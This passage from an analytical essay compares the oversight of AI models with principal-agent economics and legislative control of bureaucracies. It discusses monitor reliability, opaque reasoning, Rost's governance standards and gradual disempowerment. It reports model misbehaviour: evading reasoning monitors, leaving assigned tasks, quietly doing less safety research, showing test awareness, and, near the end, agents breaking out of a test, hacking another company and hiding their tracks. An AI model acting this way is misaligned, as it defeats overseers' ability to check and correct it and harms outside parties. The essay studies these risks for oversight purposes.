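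A fall in flags is hard to interpret when the monitors may also have got worse. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 cases. If they flag the next model 40 times, it may have misbehaved 50 times with equally good monitoring, or 100 times with monitors that now catch only 40 per cent. The same problem, known as observational equivalence, made it hard to tell whether Congress controlled its agencies. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other evaluations, so some of the improvement is probably real. In the British tests, however, Astra went outside its task far more often than Sol, which did so in only 6.3 per cent of runs.

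Developers' choices will partly determine whether people can inspect future models. Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the loss of visible reasoning partly to model design, training methods and the wish to save on computing costs. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared competitors would copy and extend Astra's design until models' reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. So far the trend is against Caputo's hope. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

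### What principal-agent models can say

Economists have studied delegation for decades, so their models might show how much an AI agent could gain at people's expense. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems with slightly wrong goals gradually gain influence over the world. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this was an ordinary agency problem, and that economists' models gave no reason to expect disaster. In those models, an agent who is hard to monitor can gain "agency rents", such as pay for work he didn't do, but these are usually modest.

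Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming unusually large rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents, accumulate wealth and influence, and later use both against people's interests. The models cover what an agent gains from a task but not what it does with those gains, so they neither support nor refute his scenario. AI systems may also earn no rents if many of them compete for the same work, or if the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In Niskanen's model the bureau makes that offer, which is why it does well.

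The models are even less informative about accidents in which a system does something its designers never imagined. Most of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The earlier model of discretion also assumed that the legislature knew the agency's bias. If the legislature believes the bias is 1, it sets a ceiling of 2. If the true bias is 2, the average loss is 2.5, not much worse than the 2.2 it could have achieved had it known the true bias. But if the bias is 5 or more, the agency always sets policy at the ceiling, and the average loss is 7, compared with 3 under a fixed rule. A ceiling on one kind of policy also doesn't stop a harmful action of a different kind.

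Economists have also seldom modelled a principal who is less capable than the agent. A 2020 search, which included asking contract theorists, found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, which may not be possible with a very powerful AI system. Some people reply that the "contract" with an AI system is the motivation its developers give it, which the system would have reason to preserve, but this helps only if they gave it the right motivation.

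Others object that this dismisses the economics too quickly. Employers and shareholders are often unaware of what their agents could do, so if such ignorance regularly caused disasters, economists would have had good reason to model it. Those who expect AI to be different therefore bear some burden of proof. But we can't tell from experience with human agents how large the gap in ability might become.

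### Overseers who cannot judge the agent

Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that all theories of governance assume that governors and governed have comparable minds. He imagines an AI authority with a limited mandate but far greater abilities than any human institution. He applies six standards to it, including accountability and whether people can shut it down, and finds that it fails at least four.

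Rost compares this authority with a central bank, which publishes its reasoning, answers to legislators, and has leaders whom politicians can replace. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor or choose a different one next time. But all three checks require overseers who can judge the bank's work. If overseers can't judge an AI system's work, Rost expects the checks to fail together. If each check misses one departure in five, all three will miss one in 125 when they fail independently, but one in five when they always miss the same ones.

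He also distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet read from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access. Better tools might solve the first problem but not the second. Astra's hidden or missing reasoning is evidence only of the first.

Critics could say that the result is built in, because Rost applies democratic standards to something he has defined as too capable for its overseers to check. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, and that central banks largely meet the one for accountability. This shows that the standards can be met, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough to keep the checks working, so a radical gap defeats the checks by definition. Nobody knows whether AI will create a gap that large. Rost's more useful point is that several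 checks may depend on the same expertise.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines whole institutions. It argues that governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did most of this work, a government could neglect its citizens at less risk to itself, even if every system did what its operator wanted. The paper's closest historical example is states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and still taxes its citizens heavily.

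Human officials and soldiers can question or refuse orders. Governments may prefer AI systems partly because, if successfully controlled, they wouldn't challenge authority out of personal conviction. That would reduce bureaucratic drift, but it would also remove a safeguard, though an unreliable one. US postal officials refused to act against Theodore Roosevelt's opponents, but Japanese finance officials rewrote the Moritomo records.

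### Which controls would carry over?

On a hopeful reading of the record, legislatures have kept expert agencies roughly within limits for more than a century without matching their expertise. But those limits seem to have relied on budgets, officials' careers, rival experts and time to react, which may not work the same way with AI.

| Control | What it depends on | Does an AI system supply it? |
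|---|---|---|
| Limits on discretion | An agent that respects them, or someone able to enforce them | Partly; explicit limits helped in tests |
| Required reasons | Stated reasons that match the real ones | Partly, and less reliably in OpenAI's recent models |
| Budget cuts and dismissal | Officials who want money or a career | No, but developers can retrain it or shut it down |
| Training and selection | Power to shape what the agent wants | Yes, though training can go wrong |
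| Rival experts | Experts with different aims and sources | Only if the rival systems don't share the same faults |
| Fire alarms | People who notice harm and can trace it | No; opacity makes harm harder to trace |
| New laws and court rulings | Time to react | No; speed leaves less of it |
| Officials' refusal | Staff willing to disobey | Not if it follows every order |

Unlike a legislature with its officials, developers can copy an AI system, run it on the same task many times with one detail changed, and retrain it if they dislike the result. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI used closely matched tasks to show that its GPT-6 Astra model quietly did less work on safety research than on other research, much as some officials shirk work they object to. By contrast, researchers had to wait for an election to compare the same procurement officers under different presidents.

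Copying also has a drawback, because a fault in one copy of a model will probably be in all of them. Tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

The speed of AI systems mostly makes them harder to oversee. Congress took about two years to restrict the Federal Trade Commission's plans for children's advertising, and officials neglected the residence rule on irrigated farms for decades before a court objected. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise closely. According to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying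 to cover their tracks. OpenAI has since told members of Congress that it is developing automated shutdown for its models, which could partly offset the slowness of human oversight, provided its monitors detect the problem.
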